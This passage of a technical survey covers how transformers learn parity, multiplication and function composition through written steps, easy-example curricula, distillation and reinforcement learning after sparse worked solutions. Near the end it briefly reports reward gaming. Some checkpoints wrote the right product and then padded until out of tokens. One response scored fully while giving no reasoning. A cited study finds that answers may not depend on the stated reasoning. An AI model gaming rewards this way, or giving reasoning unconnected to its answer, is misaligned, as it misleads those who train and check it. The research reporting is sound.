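| Digits | Tokens in the chain | Steps written at test time | Answers only | Distillation | Gradual removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 97% | 100% |
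| 5 × 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 7 × 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | Not reported | 95% |
| 9 × 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | Not reported | 99% |

The last stage of gradual removal uses the same data as end-to-end training and differs only in its starting weights. At nine digits, this difference raises accuracy from 0% to 99%.

The method is fragile. On seven-digit numbers, accuracy fell when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8, or when they removed tokens from the end of the chain. On eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small failed without any of the chain. With only part of it removed, the model still got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as with the full chain.

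The gains were also smaller outside arithmetic. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 68% with written steps, 38% with answers only and 51% after training that gradually removed the steps. Gradual removal therefore kept less than half of the benefit of written steps.

Bai and colleagues examined how their small model reached 100% accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers after training with gradual removal of the intermediate steps. In the first layer, each attention head picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their product at an earlier position in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for the current answer digit. The model trained on running sums developed a similar structure, along with one head that attends to all the required digits at once.

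### Globality

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues propose a single measure, the globality degree, for which tasks need intermediate steps (*How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, 2024). It is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with a count of how often each token occurs, carry information about the answer that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows. For the parity of k hidden bits, with k at most half the input, the globality degree is k, because any k − 1 of the bits are independent of the answer.

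The main example is a graph task. The input lists the edges of a graph with 2n points, which form either one loop or two loops of n points each. The model has to tell whether two marked points are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least n. A model in the style of GPT-2 with 10 million parameters couldn't learn the task for n = 7 or more in 100,000 updates, each on 512 fresh examples. With 25 and 85 million parameters, the number of updates needed to learn the task still grew roughly exponentially with n.

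Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance exactly when the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove one direction for a variant of the loop task, showing that a polynomial-size transformer with random starting weights, trained by full gradient descent with polynomial resources, never does noticeably better than chance. The proof requires the model to treat all input positions alike at the start, since a position code that marked the relevant bits in advance could make a hard parity easy.

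One simple task casts doubt on the other direction. The sum of all the numbers in a sequence modulo 5 has globality degree zero, since the token counts determine it. Yet Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found that a six-layer transformer learned modular sums from answers alone only for very short sequences and small moduli. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because they counted a task as learned only when predictions were near-perfect, and the conjecture predicts only some improvement over chance.

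Globality degree can also be measured for each step of a scratchpad. When the scratchpad records running products, each step of parity has a globality degree of only 2. In the loop task, the scratchpad can follow the edges from one marked point until it reaches the other or returns to the start. This lowers the globality degree to 3, and transformers learned the task easily with this scratchpad.

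Abbe and colleagues extend their negative theorem to models that choose their own intermediate tokens and are trained only on the final answer. A scratchpad alone is therefore not enough, and the training data must also supply steps that each depend on few tokens.

### Steps that work for longer problems

A scratchpad can make a task learnable and still fail on longer problems, as in the GPT-3 experiments. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on graphs of 24 points in which the marked points, if connected, were six steps apart. With the path written out, the model quickly reached perfect accuracy on these graphs. It failed when the points were 12 steps apart, although the graphs were no larger.

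They fixed this with an inductive scratchpad, a chain of states in which the model computes each new state from only the question and the previous state. During training, a mask hides all older states, and renumbering the positions gives every step the same form. The model therefore learns a single transition rule, similar to the reused rule that Joshi and colleagues assume in their theory.

With this masking, the model could follow the longer paths. On parity, models trained on up to 30 bits worked on 50 to 55 bits. On addition, one version generalized from 10 digits to 18 and another from 4 to 26. Both tasks also relied on unusual input formats, with random spaces or random tokens among the digits, so the masking alone doesn't explain these results.

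*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid, so that each step of long multiplication moves numbers only between neighbouring cells. Several kinds of network learned to predict the next state of the grid from the current one, training on numbers of two to six bits. A 321-parameter network that applies the same local rule to every cell then correctly multiplied all 50 pairs of 4,096-bit numbers tested. Transformers also got every step right during training, but failed on longer numbers when they had to apply the rule they had learned repeatedly.

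Wei concludes that multiplication has no inherent long-range dependencies and that the usual way of writing it as a line of text creates them. The grid experiment shows how much the layout matters. But the grid starts with all the digit products computed, and the training data give the correct next state at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn multiplication from answers alone.

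### Coarser labels and labels in a different place

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested what happens when some of the steps are missing. Their task uses the group A₅, the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. The input is a sequence of n rearrangements, and the answer is the single rearrangement equivalent to performing them all in order. Transformers that learned to write the running result after every element solved the task for all lengths up to 128. When the chain of written steps contained only every k-th running result, accuracy stayed at chance, 1 in 60, for every chain shorter than the input.

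One explanation is the size of the search. A step that combines the previous result with one new element has 3,600 possible inputs, a step with two new elements has 216,000, and a step with three has nearly 13 million. As with parity, partial progress does not improve predictions, because the result is equally likely to be any of the 60 rearrangements if even one random element is unknown.

He and colleagues take the result to mean that a chain must grow with the input, since a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of sequential steps in one pass. That limit is real, but it probably doesn't explain this failure. In another test, a four-layer model trained with a label at every position but no written chain tracked the running result over about 30 elements in a single pass, so four layers should be more than enough to multiply two or three new elements.

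The depth limit explains why those labels eventually stopped helping. Without a written chain, accuracy collapsed at 16 elements for two layers and at 64 for four, while eight layers still got 89% right at 64. The theory predicts that, for long enough inputs, no training can make a model answer correctly in one pass, though this relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption about shallow circuits. Four-digit multiplication is short enough to fall below this limit, which is why labels on hidden values were sufficient there.

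Ebrahimi and colleagues trained models to predict the running sums of a sequence, and compared two positions for these labels. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 modulo 5, the running sums are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. A model can write them one after another once it has read the whole sequence, or predict each sum as it reads the corresponding number. The researchers searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded. With numbers modulo 5 and sequences of up to 20 numbers, the six-layer transformer needed about 1,700 examples when it wrote the sums afterwards and about 2 million when it predicted them along the way.

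In the first case, the transformer can look up the sum it has just written and add one number. In the second, it has to compute each sum from the inputs in one pass. Recurrent networks showed the opposite preference, and they also learned from answers alone at lengths and moduli where the transformer failed. How much a set of step labels helps therefore depends on the network.

### A ten-step composition learned without written steps

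Composing functions means using the output of one as the input of the next. Writing down the intermediate value can help even without special training. Hahn and Goyal (2023) prove in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* that when a prompt asks for the intermediate value, each of two steps has its own error bound, and the errors then shrink faster as the prompt includes more examples. They also saw this benefit in small transformers.

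Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found a long composition that models learn without writing out intermediate steps. They built a graph in which many separate paths lead out from a central point. In one part of the training, the model names a neighbour of a given point, until it has memorized every link in both directions. In the other part, it gets the last point of a path and names the first point after the centre. They used 75% of the paths for this second part and tested the model on the rest.

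Transformers reached up to 100% accuracy on unseen paths, in graphs of up to 50,000 points. If such a graph has 5,000 paths of ten points each, guessing succeeds once in 5,000 attempts. The task should be very hard to learn from the final result alone if the model stores the links as a lookup table, because it then has to trace the path back from the last point, one link at a time, for up to ten steps. The number of possible compositions grows exponentially with path length, and all the wrong ones have about the same loss, so the gradient doesn't point toward the right one.

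Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this to how the model stores the links. Each point has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and points on the same path end up with similar embeddings. The model can therefore answer the question with one comparison instead of ten steps, by finding the starting point whose embedding best matches that of the last point.

Experiments support this explanation. The similar embeddings appeared even when the model trained only on single links, and it could then learn the path task with further training. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, the model failed. It is still unclear why the network arranges its memory this way. In small graphs, gradient descent can find a lookup table in about two updates, while the arrangement by path takes around 100.

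The model practises every step as a separate task, so the experiment is not strictly end-to-end training, even though the model never sees the steps of a path in order as targets. The links contain all the information needed to connect the two ends of an unseen path, and the model only has to find a convenient way to use it. A model that learns parity from answers alone does not get to practise the individual steps.

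The exponential estimate for composition assumed that the model stores facts in one way, and it failed when the model stored them differently. The gradient bound for parity makes no assumption about storage, so that failure doesn't weaken it. Before applying a worst-case argument to a new task, one has to check whether it rules out every representation the network could learn or only the obvious one.

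Models still fail on the same graphs, even tiny ones, when the edges appear in the prompt and the node names change with every example, because they can't build up fixed embeddings for the nodes.

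## Easy examples in place of step labels

In the cases so far, the data supplied correct intermediate results or let the model practise each step separately. Some hard tasks also become learnable from final answers alone if some of the examples are easy. For parity, the easy examples are strings in which most bits are +1.

### Strings with few −1s

If a string contains a single −1, its parity is −1 when that position belongs to the hidden subset and +1 when it doesn't. The answer therefore tells the learner whether that position matters, as a step label would. If each of 32 bits is −1 with probability 0.05, about a third of the strings contain exactly one −1. A learner that picks out these strings needs about 400 examples in total to determine which positions are in the subset.

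Gradient descent uses only averages, but biasing the bits changes these too. Suppose the bits are independent with mean μ and the hidden subset has k bits. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, whose average is μ^(k−1). Multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits, whose average is μ^(k+1). For k = 16 and μ = 0.9, the correlations with the label are therefore 0.206 for a relevant bit and 0.167 for an irrelevant one. If the bits are evenly balanced, μ is 0 and so are both correlations.

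The difference is easier to measure after subtracting the averages of the bit and the label. An irrelevant bit then has an expected score of 0, and a relevant one has μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1). A learner can estimate this score for all 32 positions and keep those that score more than half the expected score of a relevant bit. The table gives rough estimates of how many examples the learner needs to classify every position correctly about 999 times in 1,000.

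| Mean of each bit | Correlation with a relevant bit | Correlation with an irrelevant bit | Difference | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.000008 | 0.00002 | 90 billion |
| 0.9 | 0.206 | 0.167 | 0.039 | 9,000 |
| 0.94 | 0.395 | 0.349 | 0.046 | 5,000 |

The biased strings save computing time, not data, because 32 averages replace the search through 601 million subsets.

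The bias also makes partial progress measurable. If two parities of k bits share m positions, their covariance (the correlation after subtracting the averages) is μ^(2k−2m) − μ^(2k). A guess with 15 of the 16 positions right therefore has a covariance of 0.78 with the target when μ is 0.9, and exactly 0 on balanced bits. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) gives this formula but misprints the first exponent as 2k − m.

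### Biased strings first, balanced strings second

Finding the subset isn't enough for an ordinary network, which has no built-in assumption that the target is a parity. A string of 100 bits, each −1 with probability 1/40, has 2.5 −1s on average, while a balanced string has about 50. A network can fit the sparse strings perfectly without being trained on anything like the balanced ones.

Cornacchia and Mossel therefore train in two stages, first on biased strings and then on balanced ones. They prove that this works for a network with one hidden layer and any subset of even size k. The first layer learns which bits matter from a single large batch of biased strings, and the second layer then learns from balanced strings how to compute the answer from those bits. The proof uses a covariance loss, which subtracts the averages as above. The network needs roughly k hidden units and k⁴ steps on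 batches of d²k³ examples, or about d³k⁸ operations in total, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on the error rate.

For a subset of 20 out of 100 bits, d³k⁸ is about 3 × 10¹⁶. A second theorem covers the more common hinge loss, but its operation count of d¹⁹ is 10³⁸, far more than it would take to check all 5 × 10²⁰ subsets. Both theorems also assume convenient starting weights and training one layer at a time.

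The experiments are closer to normal practice. Cornacchia and Mossel trained a network with 100 hidden units on the same task, the parity of 20 out of 100 bits, using ordinary squared error. With the curriculum, the network learned it in 16,000 epochs. Its error on balanced strings stayed at 50% throughout the first stage and dropped quickly once the second began. Without the curriculum, the network was still at chance after 25,000 epochs.

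Examples can also be too easy. On a parity of 10 out of 100 bits, training took more than 100,000 steps when the first-stage bits were nearly balanced, and also when they were +1 with probability 0.999. In the second case, about 90% of the strings are all +1s, and their label is always +1.

### When the order matters

The two-stage method assumes that someone can supply correct answers for strings from any chosen distribution. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) removes this assumption by giving both learners the same data, a mixture in which a small fraction ρ of the strings have few −1s. One learner trains on those strings first and then on the whole mixture, while the other trains on the whole mixture throughout.

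When trained on the easy strings first, a network with one hidden layer of at least k + 1 units learns any parity of fixed size k in about d steps. The weights on the relevant bits grow and the others stay near zero. The network then has to learn a function of the sum of the k relevant bits, and that sum takes only k + 1 values.

For the unordered learner, Abbe and colleagues prove that accuracy after T steps is at most

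½ + (TPA/τ)·(1/N + Cρ²μ^(4k) + 1/B)^(1/2).

P is the size of the network, A caps the size of the gradients, τ is the amount of noise added to them, B is the batch size, N is the number of candidate subsets, and C depends only on k. The easy strings enter only through the term with ρ, so when they are rare, the learner does little better than with balanced strings alone. If k is at least 6 and ρ is about d⁻⁴, a network with about d weights needs on the order of d² steps instead of d.

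This gap is narrower than it may look. The comparison counts only training steps, but at 100 bits, d⁻⁴ means one easy string in 100 million, so the curriculum learner has to sort through about 100 million strings to find each one. The lower bound also requires noisy gradients and, at 100 bits, batches of at least about 10¹⁶ examples.

Abbe and colleagues also compared the two methods on a parity of 5 out of 100 bits, using a network with four hidden layers, a batch size of 64 and a mean of 0.98 for the easy strings. Training took longer as the fraction of easy strings, ρ, shrank, except with the curriculum, where the number of steps didn't depend on ρ. The curriculum saved the most examples when 1% of the strings were easy. When half were easy, training on the easy ones first took more steps than training on the mixture.

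Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, argue that the order isn't essential. They use "positive distribution shift" for cases where training on inputs drawn differently from the test inputs makes learning easier, even though the rule for the answers stays the same. They trained a network with one hidden layer on a parity of 25 out of 50 bits, with up to 5% of the labels wrong, and tested it on balanced strings. The network learned the parity only when it was trained on an equal mixture of balanced strings and strings with mean 0.96. Training on either kind alone failed after a million steps.

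The two results are consistent. If half of every batch is easy, the signal from the easy strings is already strong, so showing them first doesn't help. If only one string in a thousand is easy, the rest of the batch obscures that signal, and sorting the data so that the easy strings come first restores it.

Medvedev and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can learn any parity from such a mixture when a fraction η of the labels is wrong, using on the order of d²·log(2d/ε)/(1 − 2η)² examples to reach an error of ε. Nobody knows an efficient method for large subsets on balanced strings alone. The easy strings help because wrong labels only reduce the size of the averages the algorithm uses. Flipping one label in ten multiplies every correlation in the table by 0.8, so the test needs about 1.6 times as many examples. The corresponding theorem for gradient descent on a network requires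 about d⁹ examples, as well as starting weights and settings chosen for the proof.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning through Internalization* that the idea also covers the gradual removal of written steps, since each stage of that method trains on a different distribution from the final task. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a small parity this way. This method still needs step labels at the start, so easy examples don't replace them. When the researchers trained transformers to track a running state over up to 25 inputs, accuracy on inputs drawn from a different distribution fell as they removed more steps.

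### Short compositions before long ones

In composition, an easy example is a shorter one. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains that alternate between facts in the prompt and facts the model must learn. In the paper's example, the prompt includes the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To answer which day John plays, the model must also have learned that a quarterback plays football.

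In the formal task, each fact table is a permutation of N elements. A k-fold chain applies a hidden permutation π₁, then a permutation σ₁ given in the input, then π₂ and σ₂, and so on up to σₖ. The hidden permutations stay the same across examples. Ignoring constants, about kN log N examples contain enough information to identify them, which is roughly 130 when k = 16 and N = 5.

Wang and colleagues prove that a statistical-query learner trained only on k-fold chains needs either a number of queries or a level of precision that grows exponentially with k. As with parity, knowing all but one of the hidden parts doesn't improve the predictions.

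A chain of length one has no such problem. Suppose the starting element is 1, the answer is 3, and the input shows that σ₁ sends 2 to 3. Then π₁ must send 1 to 2, so the example reveals one entry of a hidden table.

The curriculum doubles the chain length at each stage, from 1 to 2, 4 and so on up to k, and the transformer has log₂ k + 1 layers. The first layer learns the hidden permutations from chains of length one. Each later layer learns to join two chains that the layer below computed. One gradient step on the attention weights and one on the output weights are enough for each stage, given about k⁴N⁶ examples. This number is polynomial in k, but for 16 pairs and five elements it is about a billion, ignoring constant factors.

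A mixture of lengths also works here without explicit ordering. Until a layer learns something, it spreads its attention evenly and the layer above it gets no gradient, so the layers learn one after another even when training mixes all the lengths.

These proofs use a highly specialized network, in which each layer has its own output for one chain length and some of the weights are fixed in advance to suit the solution. Wang and colleagues also tested a standard transformer trained with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. It learned the four-fold task from 100,000 examples with a mixture of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but not from four-fold examples alone.

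Training on short chains along with long ones resembles step supervision, because the short chains can start at any point of the sequence and their answers are exactly the partial results of the long ones. With unlimited data, Wang and colleagues' mixed training objective is equivalent to predicting the results for several lengths from the same input. The designer still supplies a decomposition, but spreads it across separate examples.

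### Learning from a half-trained teacher

The easy signal can also come from another network. In distillation, a small student network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher. In progressive distillation, the student imitates snapshots saved during the teacher's training, from early to late, instead of only the finished teacher.

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, tested this on a parity of 6 out of 100 bits, with a teacher of 50,000 hidden units and students of 100. The teacher's accuracy stayed near chance for almost ten million steps and then rose sharply. They trained each student for a million steps on one intermediate snapshot of the teacher, taken at the beginning, middle or end of the rise, and then on the finished teacher. Only the student trained on the middle snapshot reached 100% accuracy.

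That snapshot is useful because of its mistakes. The true parity has no correlation with any single bit, since the strings are balanced. But halfway through the rise, the teacher's outputs correlate much more strongly with each of the six relevant bits than with the others, so the student can pick up those six bits first. These correlations fade with further training, so the finished teacher, which is nearly always right, helps no more than the true labels do.

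Panigrahi and colleagues prove that the intermediate snapshot lets the student learn from fewer examples. Without it, a student of moderate width trained by gradient descent on single passes over the data needs on the order of d^(k−1) examples, or 10¹⁰ here. They also report faster or better training for small transformers on artificial grammars and for a BERT model on Wikipedia and books, where the snapshots captured progressively longer context.

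This method doesn't require anyone to write steps or choose easy inputs, but it does require training a teacher that solves the task, in this case one 500 times as wide as the student. That is possible with six hidden bits, but with 32 hidden bits out of 64 the teacher would not learn the task, so its snapshots could not be used to train the student.

### What easy examples require, and where they mislead

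A designer who uses easy examples needs to know much less than one who writes step labels. For parity, the designer needs to know only that strings with few −1s are informative, not which bits are in the subset. Cornacchia and Mossel found in one run that strings with few +1s also work. But the designer must be able to get correct answers for the easy strings. Sorting existing data won't help if it contains only random, balanced strings, because a random string of 100 bits has five or fewer −1s about once in 10²² draws.

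The easy examples must also follow the same rule as the hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions, called Hamming mixtures, that break this condition. The answer is the parity of one subset of the bits when the string contains few +1s, and of a completely different subset when it contains more. Suppose the strings have 100 bits and the boundary is at 37.5% +1s. If each bit of the easy strings is +1 with probability 1/4, more than 99% of them fall below the boundary, while more than 99% of balanced strings fall above it. The network learns the first subset from the easy strings, which doesn't help on the test.

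They prove that for every curriculum with a bounded number of stages, there is a Hamming mixture that noisy gradient descent can't learn in polynomially many steps using that curriculum. They conjecture that a gradual shift from biased to balanced strings would work, because the learner would see every kind of string along the way. The easy data doesn't reveal a curriculum's failure, so the designer needs some hard examples with correct answers to detect it.

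Even functions with a single consistent rule may have no useful easy examples. Medvedev and colleagues distinguish between choosing inputs with and without knowledge of the target. With that knowledge, any function with a small circuit is learnable, even with wrong labels, but they acknowledge that the proof amounts to cheating, because the inputs encode a description of the target and a specially built network decodes it and ignores the labels. Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether well-chosen inputs could make every such function learnable by standard gradient descent on a standard network.

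Under cryptographic assumptions, some small circuits remain hard to learn from any choice of inputs that doesn't depend on the target. Secure pseudorandom functions are an example, because their outputs stay unpredictable even to an attacker who picks the inputs. Yet by Wies and colleagues' theorem, a simple recurrent network can learn such a function from the outputs of its circuit's gates. Parity has easy inputs because its answer is simple when most bits are +1. Step labels don't depend on such a shortcut, but whoever writes them must be able to compute every step.

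## A few worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning

A model may not need step labels on every training example. It can learn the steps from a small share of examples that include them, and reinforcement learning can then make it use them every time. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study this combination in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They assume that the training data already contain correct and detailed solutions, though perhaps very few, and argue that this is a natural assumption about internet text even for the hardest tasks.

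### Long and short answers to the same question

The main task is to compute the parity of all d input bits. A fraction p of the training examples use a long form, which gives the running products x₁, x₁x₂ and so on up to the answer. The rest use a short form, which gives only the answer. For the input +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the long form is +1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and the short form is −1. Both forms finish with an end token.

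A transformer trains on this mixture by next-token prediction. It learns the long form quickly, because each running product is the previous one times a single input bit. When d is large, it does no better than chance on the short form, as when it trains on answers alone.

The model also learns how common each form is, since the next-token loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. If we sample each token with the probability the model gives it, a fraction p of the responses are long and correct, and the rest are short guesses that are right half the time. The accuracy is p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2, or 62.5% for p = 0.25. The transformers' accuracy matched this formula at every p that Tsilivis and colleagues report.

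### Where the threshold of one third comes from

Accuracy looks quite different under greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token.

The first token is x₁ in every long example and the answer in every short one. For a model that can't compute the parity, the answer equals x₁ half the time, so the first token is x₁ with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. This is more than one half, so greedy decoding starts with x₁.

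The model must then either continue or stop. Two kinds of example begin with x₁: the long ones, a fraction p of the data, and the short ones whose answer happens to equal x₁, a fraction (1 − p)/2. The model continues with probability

p / ((1 + p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). Continuing is the more probable choice only if 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3.

Below that value, greedy decoding writes the first input bit and stops. With p = 0.25, for example, the model stops there with probability 0.6. On the five-bit input above, it wrongly answers +1. Over all inputs it is right half the time, no better than chance, even though the model has learned a perfect method for the task.

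Transformers trained on 25 bits went from chance to correct answers at about p = 1/3, as the calculation predicts. On 50 bits, a model trained with p = 0.75 quickly learned to answer correctly, while models trained with a small p were still at chance after 12.8 million sequences.

### Doubling the odds in each round

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) is the simplest of the three reinforcement learning algorithms in the paper. It samples responses from the model, discards those that earn no reward, trains on the rest by next-token prediction, and repeats.

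If the model has learned the long form, all its long responses and half of its short ones are correct. Discarding the wrong responses leaves a fraction p of the original responses that are long and (1 − p)/2 that are short, so the share of long responses in the new training data is 2p/(1 + p). This doubles the odds of a long response from p/(1 − p) to 2p/(1 − p). The table shows this for p = 0.05.

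| Round | Share of long responses | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 52.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.095 | 54.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.174 | 58.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.296 | 64.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.457 | 72.9% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning changes the model's most probable response from a guess to a method it had already learned. It does not make the model better at computing the parity in one step.

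After n rounds the odds are 2ⁿ times the original odds, so the share of long examples passes one third once 2ⁿ exceeds (1 − p)/(2p). That takes 9 rounds if one example in a thousand is long, and 19 if one in a million is. But a model that writes one long response in a million attempts still needs about a million attempts on average to produce one that the filter can keep.

### The two theorems

Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a chain of linear predictors like Malach's, with one predictor for each output position. From the second position on, each predictor takes as input all earlier tokens and the product of the latest token with each input bit. Stochastic gradient descent trains the predictors with a penalty on large weights.

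- Theorem 1 covers next-token prediction with p below 3/4. After a number of updates polynomial in d, 1/p and 1/ε, the model with high probability writes the correct long response with probability p and the correct short one with probability (1 − p)/2, both up to an error of order ε. Under greedy decoding it writes x₁ and stops if p < 1/3, and otherwise writes the full correct chain.
- Theorem 2 covers STaR after this training, with p < 1/3 and ε at most a small constant times p/(1 − p). After a number of rounds of order log((1 − p)/p), greedy decoding gives the full correct chain on every input. Until then the share of long responses follows the doubling rule, with an error of order 2ⁿε after n rounds.

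If p shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/d, the total number of updates is polynomial in d. This guarantee does not hold if worked solutions are exponentially rare.

The negative half of Theorem 1 is weaker evidence than it may seem. Its predictor for the first position is linear in the input bits, so it can't represent the parity however much data it gets, whereas a small transformer can represent the parity but doesn't learn it. To address this, Tsilivis and colleagues show that any logistic model that can combine the parities of all smaller subsets, but not the full parity, reaches the same first-token probability of (1 + p)/2. They expect a transformer to be limited in the same way until it has trained for exponentially many steps.

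In the proof of Theorem 2, every round restarts from zero weights, so what the model learned in earlier rounds carries over only through the responses that passed the filter. Each round is therefore step supervision on labels generated by the previous model.

The theorems don't predict practical training times. For 50 bits and p = 0.05, the bound on the number of updates exceeds 10²⁴ per round, even ignoring its constants.

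### Checking the whole chain or only the answer

The reward in Theorem 2 accepts only two responses, the complete correct chain and the bare correct answer. It returns a single number for the whole response, but computing that number requires every running product. The experiments also use a final-answer reward.

The two rewards differ when the model makes mistakes within its chains. Suppose it gets each of 50 steps wrong with probability 1%. About 61% of its long responses then contain no error, but 68% end in the right answer, because two errors cancel. Under the final-answer reward, about one in nine of the long responses the model trains on has a faulty step. The stricter reward excludes these responses but raises the share of long responses more slowly, multiplying the odds by 1.21 per round instead of 1.36.

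Tsilivis and colleagues tried both rewards with three algorithms: STaR, REINFORCE and GRPO. The last two also make responses with a below-average reward less likely. Nearly all combinations worked over a range of sampling temperatures (a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more common). The notable exception was STaR with the final-answer reward and a high temperature, which made training unstable. They attribute this to the sparse reward and the lack of any penalty in STaR. A high temperature also puts more errors into the chains, and STaR trains the model to imitate every chain that ends correctly, even if it contains errors.

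On parity, the model can reliably get the right answer only by writing a long response, so the answer has to depend on the written steps. This isn't true of every task. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and whether an outside checker can reach the same answer from that reasoning. Both measures increased reliably only on tasks where reinforcement learning raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

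### Results on 50 bits

The main experiment used p = 0.25 and GRPO with the final-answer reward. Accuracy under greedy decoding rose from 50% to 100% after a tiny fraction of the sequences that next-token prediction had used, while response length grew from 1 token to 50. The result held for two transformer designs and for depths of two to eight layers.

When reinforcement learning started too early, responses could get longer without becoming correct. With p = 0.1, it worked after 20,000 updates of next-token prediction. With p = 0.05, it was unreliable after 20,000 updates and worked more often after 50,000. Under the doubling rule, training at p = 0.05 should succeed in four rounds, but only once the model has learned the long form. With batches of 256, the p = 0.05 model had seen about 256,000 long examples after 20,000 updates and 640,000 after 50,000, while the p = 0.1 model had seen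 512,000 after 20,000. The number of worked solutions may therefore matter more than their share.

On short inputs, next-token prediction alone eventually learns the parity. At 12 bits, one of three runs learned it within 100,000 updates, or 25.6 million sequences, although only 4,096 different inputs exist. Between 6 and 12 bits, the ratio of sequences needed without reinforcement learning to sequences needed with it seemed to grow exponentially with input length. This estimate is rough because it relies on three runs per length and a handful of checkpoints.

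Training could succeed even when the data contained wrong steps. In one test, each running product in the long examples was wrong with probability 0.1, and the errors carried over to later products. After next-token prediction, the sampled answers showed no visible relation to the true ones, but some combinations of reinforcement learning algorithm and temperature still produced a model that solved the task. Each step was more likely to be right than wrong, so the most probable chain was still the correct one.

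### Multiplication

Tsilivis and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models from random weights on 808,000 problems that multiply two numbers of four, five or seven digits. A fraction p of the problems included full working by the school method.

When p was small, greedy accuracy stayed near 0% throughout next-token prediction. In some runs, sampled accuracy jumped to about p, which means the model had learned the long form and used it in about that fraction of its samples. GRPO with the final-answer reward then quickly raised greedy accuracy, in some cases to nearly 100%.

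The threshold here is about one half. Long responses begin with a digit and short ones with the marker that precedes the answer, so the first token determines the form, and greedy decoding chooses the long form only if it is the more common one. A short response has to guess the product of two five-digit numbers, which succeeds about once in ten billion attempts, so a perfect filter would remove practically all short responses in a single round.

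The method failed at seven digits with p = 0.1, when about 81,000 of the problems had working attached. The model did not learn the long form in any of three runs, even after up to 38 hours on one GPU, so reinforcement learning had no correct responses to reinforce. Deng and colleagues had reached 100% accuracy with the same architecture and number of digits, but their training data included working for every problem.

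A smaller failure came from the reward. On four-digit numbers, some early checkpoints learned to give the right product and then keep writing until they ran out of tokens. The reward counted these responses as correct, but the evaluation counted them as wrong.

### Llama models on school mathematics

Pretrained language models have read many worked solutions before fine-tuning, which makes results from them harder to interpret. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on half of GSM8K, keeping the worked solution in only 5% of the examples, and then ran GRPO on the other half. The reward gave a few points for the right format and 100 for a correct answer in the right place.

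Fine-tuning alone, with 5% of the solutions, left the model well below a version trained with all of them. Reinforcement learning closed the gap quickly, even when it started from the checkpoint after the first pass over the data. At the first step of reinforcement learning from this checkpoint, 31 of 32 responses to one question were wrong, and most had filler where the reasoning should be. The one correct response gave "could not solve the problem" as its reasoning and still earned the 100 points. After about 120 steps, most responses were full solutions in the style of the 5% used in fine-tuning.

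Accuracy then kept rising past that of the fully supervised version, and after thousands of steps the responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the model was by then drawing on its original pretraining. Runs without worked solutions in the fine-tuning data support this, since two of those checkpoints still learned the task and their responses didn't get longer.

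The results on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, are more ambiguous. The checkpoints fine-tuned on the fewest worked solutions had the largest relative gains from reinforcement learning. But some of their new responses ignored the format of the fine-tuning data, and Tsilivis and colleagues believe that the developers had already trained these models heavily on MATH. We therefore can't tell from these experiments how much of the gain came from the few worked solutions.

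### Why responses get longer

When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, responses grew longer during reinforcement learning. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same growth on parity, where responses grew because long ones were right more often. The common explanation is that hard problems need many sequential operations, which a model can only perform by writing more. That doesn't apply to parity, because a small transformer could compute the answer without writing any steps.

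Responses lengthen only as far as the reward requires. In a variant with 15 bits, a third, medium-length kind of example skipped every other running product. Reinforcement learning from an early checkpoint produced almost exclusively long responses, while starting from a late checkpoint, which had also learned the medium form, produced a mixture of long and medium ones. With a penalty on length, training from the late checkpoint produced a model that was both accurate and brief, but training from the early checkpoint failed. Under this reward, a full chain scored about 0.6, not much more than the average of 0.47 for a short guess.

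Several results on real models don't fit the parity account:

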